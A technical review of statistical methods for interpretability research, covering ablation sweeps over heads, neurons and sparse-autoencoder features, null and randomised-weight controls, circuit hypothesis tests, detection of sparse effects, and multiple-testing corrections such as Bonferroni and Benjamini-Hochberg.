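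One way to account for selection is to repeat the whole selection on data with no signal. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) does this for a model with 384 heads. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, either 50 or 150 of them the letter B, and the researchers measured how this count changed the model's preference between two answer words. An automated search then looked for up to 12 heads that accounted for the change. To simulate no effect, they randomly swapped the "high" and "low" labels within pairs of prompts and reran the entire search 99 times. The real search scored 2.69, higher than all 99 reruns, which gives a p-value of 0.01. They could run this test for only one of four symbol orders, because the other three produce the same prompt every time and leave too few distinct pairs to swap.

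This accounts for the search, but the null hypothesis is easier to reject than it looks. The score can't exceed the model's overall response to the count, and swapping labels removes most of that response. With 96 independent pairs, a response of 3.2 logits, the average in their main experiment, would typically shrink to about 0.3. Almost any set of heads that accounted for a good part of the response would therefore have passed. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the result didn't come from searching through noise, but it doesn't show that these heads beat other plausible ones. Li and colleagues' design also includes a better control for that, random sets drawn from the 48 heads that survived an earlier stage of the search.

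They also tested the heads on a task that hadn't been used to choose them. The model read 16 reports about an object and had to judge which of two states more of them supported. Removing eight heads chosen on the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for layer-matched random sets. Heads chosen on one task won't necessarily matter on another, so this is stronger evidence than the same result on more of the original prompts would be. However, removing heads that matter for everything the model does would also lower accuracy on this task.

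### Effects specific to one task

To check whether the five heads in GPT-2 small matter especially for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic prompts from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats. For random sets it averaged 0.011, with 90% between −0.130 and 0.163, and the p-value was 0.078. Huang then committed to one larger run with 500 prompts per task. The five heads again had a much larger effect on copying than both kinds of control, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

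There is good evidence that the heads affect copying but little that they are specialised for it. Arithmetic is also an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, and a change in log-probability is hard to interpret on a task the model can't do. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 with a p-value of 0.001, so the lack of specificity in GPT-2 small may not extend to other models.

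*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* makes a similar comparison for sparse-autoencoder features in four layers of two Pythia models. Each feature tends to be active before a particular token. The researchers removed each feature and checked whether predictions of its token got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly. The selected features clearly have specific effects as a group, but more than half failed the test individually.

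A failure could mean that the feature has no specific effect or that the test missed the effect. The researchers therefore ran positive controls, directions that should affect the chosen token because they follow the gradient of its logit. In the smaller model, 90% of these directions passed the test, but only 40% of the features did, so missed effects explain only some of the failures. In the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so a failure there is much weaker evidence that a feature has no specific effect.

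### Networks with randomised weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis that ran thousands of tests without correcting for the number of tests, and it found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT network with random weights. The paper then splits each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and tests whether each component correlates with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network was never trained. Correcting for the number of tests would remove them.

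The same paper describes a problem that correction can't fix. It compares probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, trained on ordinary BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. When the probes predicted the opinion in film reviews, they did much better than guessing on every layer of ordinary BERT, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. Even a random network passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "terrible" reveal the opinion. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The paper points out that other layers may still contain information about grammar, but these results don't show that it came from training.

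The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. In a test of whether a small Pythia model represents geography, the researchers kept its trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of places. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the final layers, where the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the networks with random layers. Randomising the embeddings as well would have attributed to the layers geography that was already in the embeddings.

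For ablation sweeps, a fully random network is usually too weak a baseline. It can't do the task, so its logit difference is near zero and removing a head changes it little. Randomising a single block or using a partly trained version of the model, both suggested in the paper, can preserve more of the behaviour and give a stricter comparison.

The paper also distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability. Estimation error is variation from a limited number of prompts or random seeds, plus mistakes such as ignoring how many tests one has run. More data and better statistics reduce it. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

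Its example is a tiny network with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B. Setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0 makes the output 1, which contradicts "B does it". The same experiment on B contradicts "A does it", leaving only "both do it".

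Because components A and B each compensate when the other is zeroed, the null hypothesis of zero effect would be true of both in a sweep that zeroes one component at a time.

### A quantile of a reference distribution

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal tests to six circuits. A circuit is a small subnetwork, made up of components and the connections between them (edges), that researchers propose as an explanation of a particular behaviour. Two of the six came from Tracr, a program that builds transformers that implement a known algorithm. The other four, which researchers had found in trained models, copy repeated text (induction), name the recipient in a sentence, choose a year later than a given one, and complete variable names in the documentation of Python code.

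In their sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits at imitating the full model. With 100 random circuits, the candidate has to beat at least 96 for the null to be rejected at the 5% level. The circuits for induction and documentation passed against random circuits 30% as large as the full model, and those for recipients and years passed even against random circuits 90% as large. Larger random circuits are more likely to contain the candidate by chance, and can do well for that reason alone.

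The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change in performance. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get a reference distribution for edges that presumably do nothing useful. The null hypothesis is that removing an edge from the original circuit has a larger effect than more than 90% of these removals. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after correction for the number of edges, the circuit is not minimal.

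They also tested whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other, and whether the model's performance is unrelated to what remains after removing the circuit. The last column below compares removing the circuit with removing random circuits of the same size from the whole model.

| Circuit | Performs as well as the model | Removal leaves nothing relevant | No unnecessary edges | Worse to remove than random circuits |
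|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Tracr, reversal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipients | No | No | No | Yes |
| Years | No | No | No | Yes |
| Documentation | No | No | Unclear | No |

It is unclear whether the documentation circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half its edges differ significantly from the reference edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the circuit that chooses years, and about 20% from the circuit that chooses recipients, without making either circuit less faithful to the model.

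In the first three columns, a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so a weak test makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their performance and removal tests miss real differences. The circuits for induction, recipients and documentation all had a measured dependence of 0.001 after rounding, but the induction circuit passed the removal test with a p-value of 0.669, while the other two failed at 0.01. The performance test counts how often the circuit wins and ignores the margin, so a circuit that was very slightly worse on every prompt would fail.

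The choice of ablation also affected the results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit for recipients or the circuit for years. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. Damage from removal alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### Removing a single direction

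Many probing studies, like sweeps over sparse-autoencoder features, test a single direction in activation space by removing it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this does not remove the information a probe detected there. A drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the model needs the information, and the absence of a drop doesn't show that the model can do without it, though researchers often draw these conclusions.

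Jiang trained small models on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting the depth of nested brackets. After removing the direction a probe had used, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. This can happen, for example, when a network stores the same value in two coordinates, because a new probe can still read the value after one is deleted. The network's performance falls only if later layers use the deleted coordinate, but the information remains in either case.

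Jiang instead removes a direction, trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance or the procedure reaches its limit. The null hypothesis is that removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions lowers accuracy as much. On the tasks with ones and permutations, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Removing the larger subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces.

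The random subspaces used for comparison must have the same dimension as the subspace being tested, because deleting a large subspace does damage whatever it contains. On the bracket task, the procedure used all 100 directions it was allowed in a layer with only 128, and deleting random subspaces of that size removed 31 to 64% of the models' accuracy above chance. The comparison was clearer for the transformer with 32 directions, where deleting the directions the procedure found removed 83% of its accuracy above chance and deleting random ones removed 4%.

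Even this procedure is not a complete test of necessity. In larger pretrained models, it reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before the budget ran out, and it targets only information that a linear probe can detect. In one small model, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% chance level, yet the model still solved the task well. A near-zero effect in a sweep over features is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't need the information, because it shows only that the model can do without that one direction, and other directions may carry the same information.

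## Why tests of the average miss a few strong components

To find out whether any component in a sweep matters, a researcher can test the null hypothesis that none has an effect. When only a few components out of thousands have an effect, they barely change the average, so a test of the average, though the obvious choice, can miss them.

### Four test statistics

Write $m_j$ for the measured mean effect of component $j$, $N$ for the number of components and $z_j = m_j/\mathrm{SE}$ for the effect in standard errors. The mean test uses

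$$\bar{m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j$$

which has a standard error of $\mathrm{SE}/\sqrt{N}$ if the components' errors are independent. It detects many small effects in the same direction. Effects in opposite directions cancel.

The sum of squares, $Q = \sum_j z_j^2$, ignores the sign of each effect, so it detects many modest effects whether they are positive or negative. If no component has an effect, $Q$ is close to $N$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2N}$. The maximum statistic, $\max_j |z_j|$, uses only the most extreme component. It detects a few strong effects, provided they exceed a threshold that allows for the number of components, such as Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% error rate by $N$.

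Higher criticism looks for an excess of small p-values. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level in 250 tests, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended Tukey's comparison from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, call the $i$-th one $p_{(i)}$, and compute

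$$HC = \max_{1 \le i \le N/2} \; \sqrt{N}\,\frac{i/N - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

The fraction of tests with a p-value of $p_{(i)}$ or less is $i/N$, and the fraction expected by chance is $p_{(i)}$. The formula expresses each gap between the two in standard deviations and takes the largest.

### The example sweep and its reverse

The table shows how often each test would detect each of three patterns of effects in a sweep of 10,000 neurons. Every test uses two-sided p-values and a 5% significance level, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance. As in the example sweep, each neuron's mean has a standard error of 0.1 logits, which the calculation treats as known, and the errors are independent.

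| True effects, in logits | Mean | Sum of squares | Maximum | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five neurons at 0.5, the rest at zero | 6% | 22% | over 99% | over 99% |
| All 10,000 neurons at 0.005 | over 99% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Half at 0.04, half at −0.04 | 5% | over 99% | 15% | over 99% |

The first row shows the example sweep. The average true effect is 5 × 0.5 / 10,000, or 0.00025. The estimated average has a standard error of 0.001, so the expected $z$ is only 0.25. The sum of squares does a little better, since the five neurons add 125 to a total whose standard deviation from chance is about 141. For the maximum, the Bonferroni threshold is 4.57 standard errors, or 0.457 logits. Each of the five neurons passes it with probability 0.67, so all five miss it only 0.4% of the time.

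In the second row, no neuron has a noticeable effect, but the average is five of its own standard errors from zero. The maximum test can't detect this shift because each neuron's distribution has moved by only a twentieth of that neuron's standard error. The third row has larger effects that cancel in the average.

Researchers therefore have to decide before seeing the data which pattern they expect. Running all four tests and reporting the best one can raise the false positive rate to nearly 19% if the tests are independent. If it is hard to choose, running each test at the 1.25% level keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. In the example sweep, the maximum test would still detect the effect about 98% of the time at that level.

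The sum-of-squares test also needs more care than the table suggests, because it is very sensitive to the standard errors. If the researcher estimates each neuron's standard error from its own 100 prompts, the squared t-statistics average 1.02 instead of 1, even when no neuron has an effect. Over 10,000 neurons this adds about 206 to the sum, and a test that ignores it gives a false positive about 43% of the time. Using the distribution of squared t-statistics as the reference avoids the problem.

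The single smallest p-value can dominate higher criticism. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) report simulations for 5,000 tests in which the critical value rises from 4.7 at the 5% level to 9.9 at the 1% level and about 30 at the 0.1% level. They often recommend a version that skips p-values below $1/N$, which lowers the three critical values to 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0. But the p-values of the five strong neurons usually fall below $1/N$, so this version skips them, although they still count towards $i$. By a rough calculation, it detects the neurons only about 60% of the time, which makes it a poor choice for a researcher who expects a few strong components.

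### How strong an effect has to be

The theory behind these tests describes when detection is possible at all. In the sparse model that Donoho and Jin analysed in 2004, most of the $N$ statistics are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fraction $N^{-\beta}$ of them, with $\beta$ between ½ and 1, have a mean of

$$\mu = \sqrt{2r \ln N}$$

A larger $\beta$ means rarer effects and a larger $r$ means stronger ones. Ingster had already derived the detection boundary, the value of $r$ that separates the possible from the impossible:

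$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\[2pt] \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

Some test separates signal from noise almost perfectly as $N$ grows if $r$ is above the boundary, but no test does better than guessing if $r$ is below it. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary and does not require knowing $\beta$ or $r$. The maximum test does as well only when $\beta$ is at least ¾, which means at most $N^{1/4}$ real effects, or 10 in a sweep of 10,000.

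With more real effects than that, each can be too weak to stand out from the largest noise values. The evidence is then an excess of moderately large values. The best place to look for weak effects is around $2\mu$ rather than $\mu$. Values near $2\mu$ are rarer, but a much larger proportion of them come from real effects.

In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) extended these results to regression, where a response depends on a few of many predictors, and compared the maximum with the analysis of variance, which amounts to the sum of squares in this setting. The sum of squares is close to optimal when at least about $\sqrt{N}$ effects are real, or 100 out of 10,000. But it can detect a single strong effect only if that effect is of the order of $N^{1/4}$ standard errors, compared with $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for the maximum. These thresholds are 10 and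 4.3 standard errors for 10,000 components, and about 32 and 5.3 for a million.

These results are for the limit of very large $N$, and differences between tests can be smaller in practice. Donoho and Jin's 2014 review simulates a million tests in which 1,000 have a mean of 2, and higher criticism separates this case well from pure noise. The maximum test would detect it only about 40% of the time, but the sum of squares would detect it almost 90% of the time, because 1,000 is exactly the square root of a million, the point where that test starts to lose power. In a sweep over GPT-2 small's 144 heads, $N^{1/4}$ is about 3.5 and $\sqrt{N}$ is 12, so the range in which higher criticism could beat both other tests is very narrow.

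Finding out which components matter takes stronger effects than finding out that some do. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, set out three thresholds for independent errors. Detection requires $r$ above $\rho^*(\beta)$, recovering most of the real effects requires $r$ above $\beta$, and recovering all of them with no false positives requires

$$r > \left(1 + \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2$$

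Five of 10,000 components correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.83. The thresholds are then 2.5, 3.9 and 6.1 standard errors, or 0.25, 0.39 and 0.61 logits in the example sweep.

Two of these numbers, 2.5 and 6.1, follow from a simple argument. The largest of 10,000 noise values is about $\sqrt{2 \ln 10{,}000}$, or 4.3 standard errors. Among the five neurons with real effects, the largest upward error is up to about $\sqrt{2 \ln 5}$, or 1.8, and the largest downward error is about the same size. To detect that something is there, only the neuron with the largest upward error has to exceed 4.3, so an effect of $4.3 - 1.8 = 2.5$ is enough. To list all five, the neuron with the largest downward error must also exceed 4.3, which takes an effect of $4.3 + 1.8 = 6.1$.

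The true effect in the example is 5 standard errors, which lies between the thresholds for recovering most and all of the five neurons. The Bonferroni test almost always finds at least one, but it finds 3.3 on average and all five only 13% of the time. Using about 160 prompts instead of 100 would raise the chance of finding all five to 80%. The detection threshold is a greater underestimate of the effect needed in a sweep of this size. At 0.25 logits, the maximum test would succeed only 14% of the time, and it needs effects of about 0.4 logits to succeed 80% of the time.

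### Errors that components share

Because every component runs on the same prompts, the errors in a real sweep are not independent. This hardly matters for one component's standard error but can ruin a test of the average. Suppose the errors of any two neurons have a correlation of just 0.01. The standard error of the average over 10,000 neurons is then

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{0.01 + \frac{0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.01$$

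instead of 0.001. The 10,000 effects of 0.005, which the mean test detected so easily, now average only half a standard error.

An ordinary t-test across the neurons would not reveal this, because it estimates the standard error from the spread among neurons, which a shared shift barely changes. The estimate would still be 0.001, and the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 85% of the time. The remedy is to average each column of the table, which gives one number per prompt, and calculate the standard error from the variation among those numbers.

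Comparing the maximum with a Bonferroni threshold keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% however the errors are correlated, as long as the individual p-values are right. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) proves a similar result for identifying which components have effects. If the effects are above the threshold for exact recovery, a suitably strict Bonferroni rule finds all of them and nothing else as $N$ grows, whatever the dependence. Below that threshold, no cut-off works for a broad class of dependent errors, even a cut-off that adapts to the data.

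Their result requires thin-tailed errors, such as normal ones, and the p-values of extreme components depend heavily on that assumption. In the 2014 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in 38 leukaemia patients. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they simulated normal noise and about 0.01 when they shuffled the real measurements. They shuffled each gene separately, which also destroys correlations between genes, so correlation can't explain the difference. Data from a few dozen patients or prompts are apparently not close enough to normal for very small p-values to be trustworthy.

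### Comparing groups of components

Researchers also use averages to compare groups, such as early and late heads, or features for numbers and features for nouns. A t-test compares the group means. A rank test checks whether members of one group tend to rank above members of the other. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference in means by the standard deviation within the groups.

All three are poor at finding a group that contains a few strong components. Suppose the example sweep is split into two groups of 5,000 neurons, with all five strong ones in the first group. Even if the researcher measured the true effects without error, the means would differ by 0.0005 and the pooled standard deviation would be 0.011, so $d$ would be 0.045, far below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Making the five neurons ten times as strong would not change $d$, because the standard deviation would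 grow by the same factor as the difference in means. A rank test does no better, because a random neuron from the first group would outrank one from the second with probability 0.5005, counting ties as half, however strong the five were.

It is also unclear what a p-value from such a test refers to, since a model's heads are not a sample. If early heads have a larger average effect than late ones on the prompts used, that is a fact about the model and needs no test. The difference may not hold on other prompts, and the number of heads provides no information about whether it will. A test that shuffles the group labels can still show whether a grouping explains the measured effects better than a random grouping would, but its result does not extend to new prompts.

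Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, made a comparison of this kind. They studied sparse-autoencoder features that respond to a single word and its variants, zeroed them, and measured the change in that word's logit. For 26,594 features from six models, they compared kinds of word with a Kruskal-Wallis test, a rank test for several groups. The p-value was 4 × 10⁻⁷². The five largest categories were:

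| Kind of word | Features | Mean change in logit | Changed by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

The p-value is a very poor measure of the size of the difference. The categories explain 1.9% of the variation in ranks (the test statistic, 496.5, divided by the number of features minus one). The test also treats every feature as independent evidence, but features from the same model are measured on the same text, and Cho and colleagues found that single-word features often persist from one layer to the next. They also found large differences between families of autoencoders and between layers. If number features are more common in some families or layers than in others, part of the difference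 between kinds of word is due to the family or layer.

Treating features as a sample is easier to justify than treating heads as one, since training another autoencoder would produce a different set of features. Interpreting the means requires the last column of the table. If the features that changed little average out to about zero, then the others lost about 0.58 logits each for function words and 0.54 for proper nouns. These effects are similar, so the means differ by a factor of three mostly because more of the function-word features matter. For numbers, more features matter and each has a larger effect, about 0.9 logits. Very few individual proper-noun features have an effect close to their mean of −0.07.

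The average is more informative for some of their other results, where the effect is common. In one check on 2,872 features from Llama-3.1-8B, removing the feature lowered the word's logit in 88.3% of cases.

A single component can also make an average misleadingly large. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed the six attention layers from a 24-layer model whose other layers use a mechanism that needs less compute, and perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154 over five trials, 66 times as high. That average makes the attention layers look much less important than random ones, but it depends on one trial that removed the model's first layer and reached a perplexity of 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, so without the outlier, removing the attention layers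 does more damage than removing random ones. Borobia and colleagues explain the outlier and urge caution, but still report the factor of 66. Six random layers out of 24 include the first one a quarter of the time, so the average mostly reflects the damage from losing that layer.

The same study tests whether layers that change the model's internal vectors more also cause more damage when removed. For the 24-layer model, the correlation was 0.547 with a p-value of 0.006. The first layer changed the vectors by 1.98, compared with an average of 0.5 to 0.6 for the others, and removing it caused the second-largest loss of accuracy. This one point may account for much of the correlation. For a second model, the correlation was 0.265 with a p-value of 0.025. That p-value matches 72 independent points, but the model has only 36 blocks, and each block's value appears twice, once for each of its two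 mechanisms.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) has a sounder design for comparing groups. It zeroes a chosen set of heads and compares the result with zeroing random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer, using examples it did not use to choose the heads. It then estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling clusters of examples, so the p-value applies to new examples, not to hypothetical new heads. But it draws only three random sets, which is too few if some of them might contain a critical head.

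### Effects confined to rare prompts

Averaging along the rows of the table causes the same problem. Suppose a neuron adds 3 logits on 2% of prompts, multiplying the odds of the right answer by 20, and has no average effect on the rest. Its mean effect over all prompts is 0.06 logits, which multiplies the odds by 1.06.

With 100 prompts and the usual standard deviation of 1 logit, that mean is about half a standard error from zero. The sample also has a 13% chance of containing no relevant prompts. The neuron would need about 9,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold. If the researcher already suspected which kind of prompt mattered, ten prompts of that kind would give a mean of 3 logits with a standard error of about 0.3.

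Sparse-autoencoder features are especially prone to this because most are inactive on most inputs. The average effect of zeroing a feature depends on the product of its activation $z$ and the output's sensitivity to it, $\Gamma$. Multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity leaves out the covariance between them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives the size of the missing part relative to the part that remains:

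$$\frac{|C|}{|M|} = |\mathrm{corr}(z, \Gamma)| \times \mathrm{CV}(z) \times \mathrm{CV}(\Gamma)$$

Here $M$ is the contribution from the product of averages, $C$ is the contribution from the covariance, and CV is the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean. A feature that fires with equal strength on 2% of inputs has a CV of 7. If the sensitivity has a CV of 1 and its correlation with the activation is 0.5, $C$ is 3.5 times as large as $M$, but the score includes only $M$. Multiplying the activation by the sensitivity on each prompt before averaging keeps $C$, although the average can still be small.

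In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made an early attempt to look past the average. They took three of the circuits that Shi and colleagues also tested, those for recipients, years and documentation, and replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from another prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on a million pairs, made from 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts.

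| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst pairs for the first two circuits were more than five standard deviations above the mean. The largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution would be almost five standard deviations above the mean, so these tails are only slightly heavier than normal. The averages for these circuits were also large, partly because the study mixed prompts and replacements more freely than the original work had.

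The patterns among the failures are more informative than their size. The recipient circuit's worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the documentation circuit's ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The years circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

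Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts are needed to estimate the upper end of a distribution. With 59 independent prompts, the largest value is above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. By the same reasoning, 149 prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one from a category that makes up 2% of all prompts. The million pairs came from only 1,000 prompts of each type, so they advise counting the pairs as 1,000 independent samples.

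Later work divides the prompts more deliberately. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, a circuit that always gives the right answer agrees with it on 95% of prompts but explains none of its errors.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes averaging for another reason. Standard methods score each connection on every example, average the scores and return one circuit, which assumes the model handles all the examples the same way. If the model used one head for half the prompts and a different head for the other half, the circuit would show both at half strength, even though the model never uses them together.

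Instead of testing a sample of inputs, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits whose output provably stays within a fixed distance of the full model's for every input in a region around chosen examples. This rules out failures inside the region, even those too rare to be likely to appear in a sample. However, the recipient circuit's failures came from changing the object in the sentence, and a guarantee for small perturbations of one prompt may not cover a prompt with a different object.

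## False positives across thousands of components

If a researcher tests every neuron in the example sweep at the 5% level, the five neurons with a real effect almost always pass. But about 500 of the 9,995 neurons with no effect also pass, so only about 1% of the neurons that pass have a real effect. At the stricter 0.1% level, an average of ten neurons with no effect still pass, along with 4.8 of the five with one.

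Some studies still report uncorrected counts. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses connections between sparse-autoencoder features, mostly from Geneformer, to predict which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene. For 36 of 599 suppressed genes, the predictions included more true responders than expected (uncorrected p < 0.05). Chance alone would produce up to 30 such results on average, so the 36 are very weak evidence that the predictions work for any gene. Kendiukhov also concludes that the predictions are poor.

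### Four corrections

The table gives four common ways to turn the $N$ p-values into a list of reported components, where $p_{(i)}$ is again the $i$-th smallest p-value. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole sweep, and $\alpha$ is the rate the researcher will accept. The false discovery rate, $q$, is the expected share of false positives among the reported components.

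| Procedure | Components to report | Error controlled | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Those with $p \le \alpha/N$ | Family-wise error rate | Any |
| Holm | Start from the smallest p-value, compare $p_{(i)}$ with $\alpha/(N-i+1)$, and stop at the first failure | Family-wise error rate | Any |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | The first $i$ components, for the largest $i$ with $p_{(i)} \le iq/N$ | False discovery rate | Independence and some positive dependence |
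| Benjamini-Yekutieli | As Benjamini-Hochberg, with $q$ divided by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ | False discovery rate | Any |

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) explains that Bonferroni's rule works under any dependence between tests because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Holm's rule relaxes the threshold slightly after each component passes, so it always finds at least as many components as Bonferroni's. In a sweep of 144 heads where 100 have strong effects, the number dividing the significance level falls from 144 to 44, but in the example sweep it falls only from 10,000 to about 9,996.

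The Benjamini-Hochberg rule ranks the $N$ components by p-value and lists those at or below a cutoff. If the cutoff is the $i$th smallest p-value, $p_{(i)}$, the list has $i$ components, and at most about $N p_{(i)}$ false positives are expected by chance. The rule takes the longest list for which $N p_{(i)}$ is no more than a fraction $q$ of $i$.

The next table applies the procedures to the example sweep, with both error rates set at 5%.

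| Procedure | Real neurons found, of five | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.0 | 500 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.9 | 0.25 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 2.9 | 0.02 |

These are averages over many repetitions of the sweep. Benjamini-Hochberg finds all five real neurons about 30% of the time, compared with 13% for Bonferroni, but it produces a false positive in roughly one sweep in five. A false discovery rate of 5% is an average across sweeps, not the share of errors in any particular list. With four or five neurons on the list, usually none is wrong, and occasionally a fifth or a quarter of them are.

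Dependence between components makes the average share of false positives among flagged components even less informative. If the same odd prompts cause errors in the estimates for many neurons, most sweeps may have no false positives and a few may have hundreds, while the average share is still 5%. *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025) limits the median share instead of the mean.

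Benjamini-Yekutieli is valid under any dependence between components, but it is a poor choice for a sweep with few real effects. For 10,000 components it divides $q$ by 9.8, which makes it stricter than Bonferroni unless it selects at least ten components. A researcher who expects five important neurons and doesn't want to assume anything about dependence would find more of them with Bonferroni or Holm, which also control a stricter error rate.

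The false discovery rate also depends on which other components are in the sweep. Suppose 100 more neurons have effects so large that any test would detect them, perhaps because they disrupt the whole model. Benjamini-Hochberg then reports about 110 neurons, of which five or six are false positives. If the researcher discards those 100 as uninteresting, about half of the remaining neurons are false positives. The family-wise error rate is the better standard for a short list of components that will each get a detailed explanation, while the false discovery rate suits a long list of candidates for further testing.

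Corrections matter less when the dataset is large and effects must reach a minimum size. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) looked for pairs of input variables whose effects on a prediction depend on each other. A second model, trained on separate data, had to reproduce each pattern at a minimum strength, and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction was applied across all pairs. In French car insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the strongest pattern, for vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of the pattern for vehicle age and region. With 179,000 rows for testing, the first result was about 370 standard errors above its minimum and the second about 270 below. All four corrections would have made the same decisions, so the list of pairs depended on the minimum strength.

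### Flipping signs and keeping the largest value

Bonferroni's rule allows for the worst possible dependence between the tests, so it can be much stricter than necessary when components behave alike. The sign-flip maximum test uses the table of effects to estimate how large the biggest chance result would be, so it needs no further runs of the model.

1. Divide each component's mean effect by its standard error to get its test value, $t_j$.
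2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On tails, reverse the sign of every component's effect on that prompt.
3. Recompute every component's test value, including its standard error, and keep only the largest absolute value in the sweep.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a large number of times, $B$, with new coin tosses.
5. Give each component the p-value

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge |t_j|\}}{B+1}$$

where $M_b$ is the largest value from draw $b$. Report the components with $p_j \le 0.05$.

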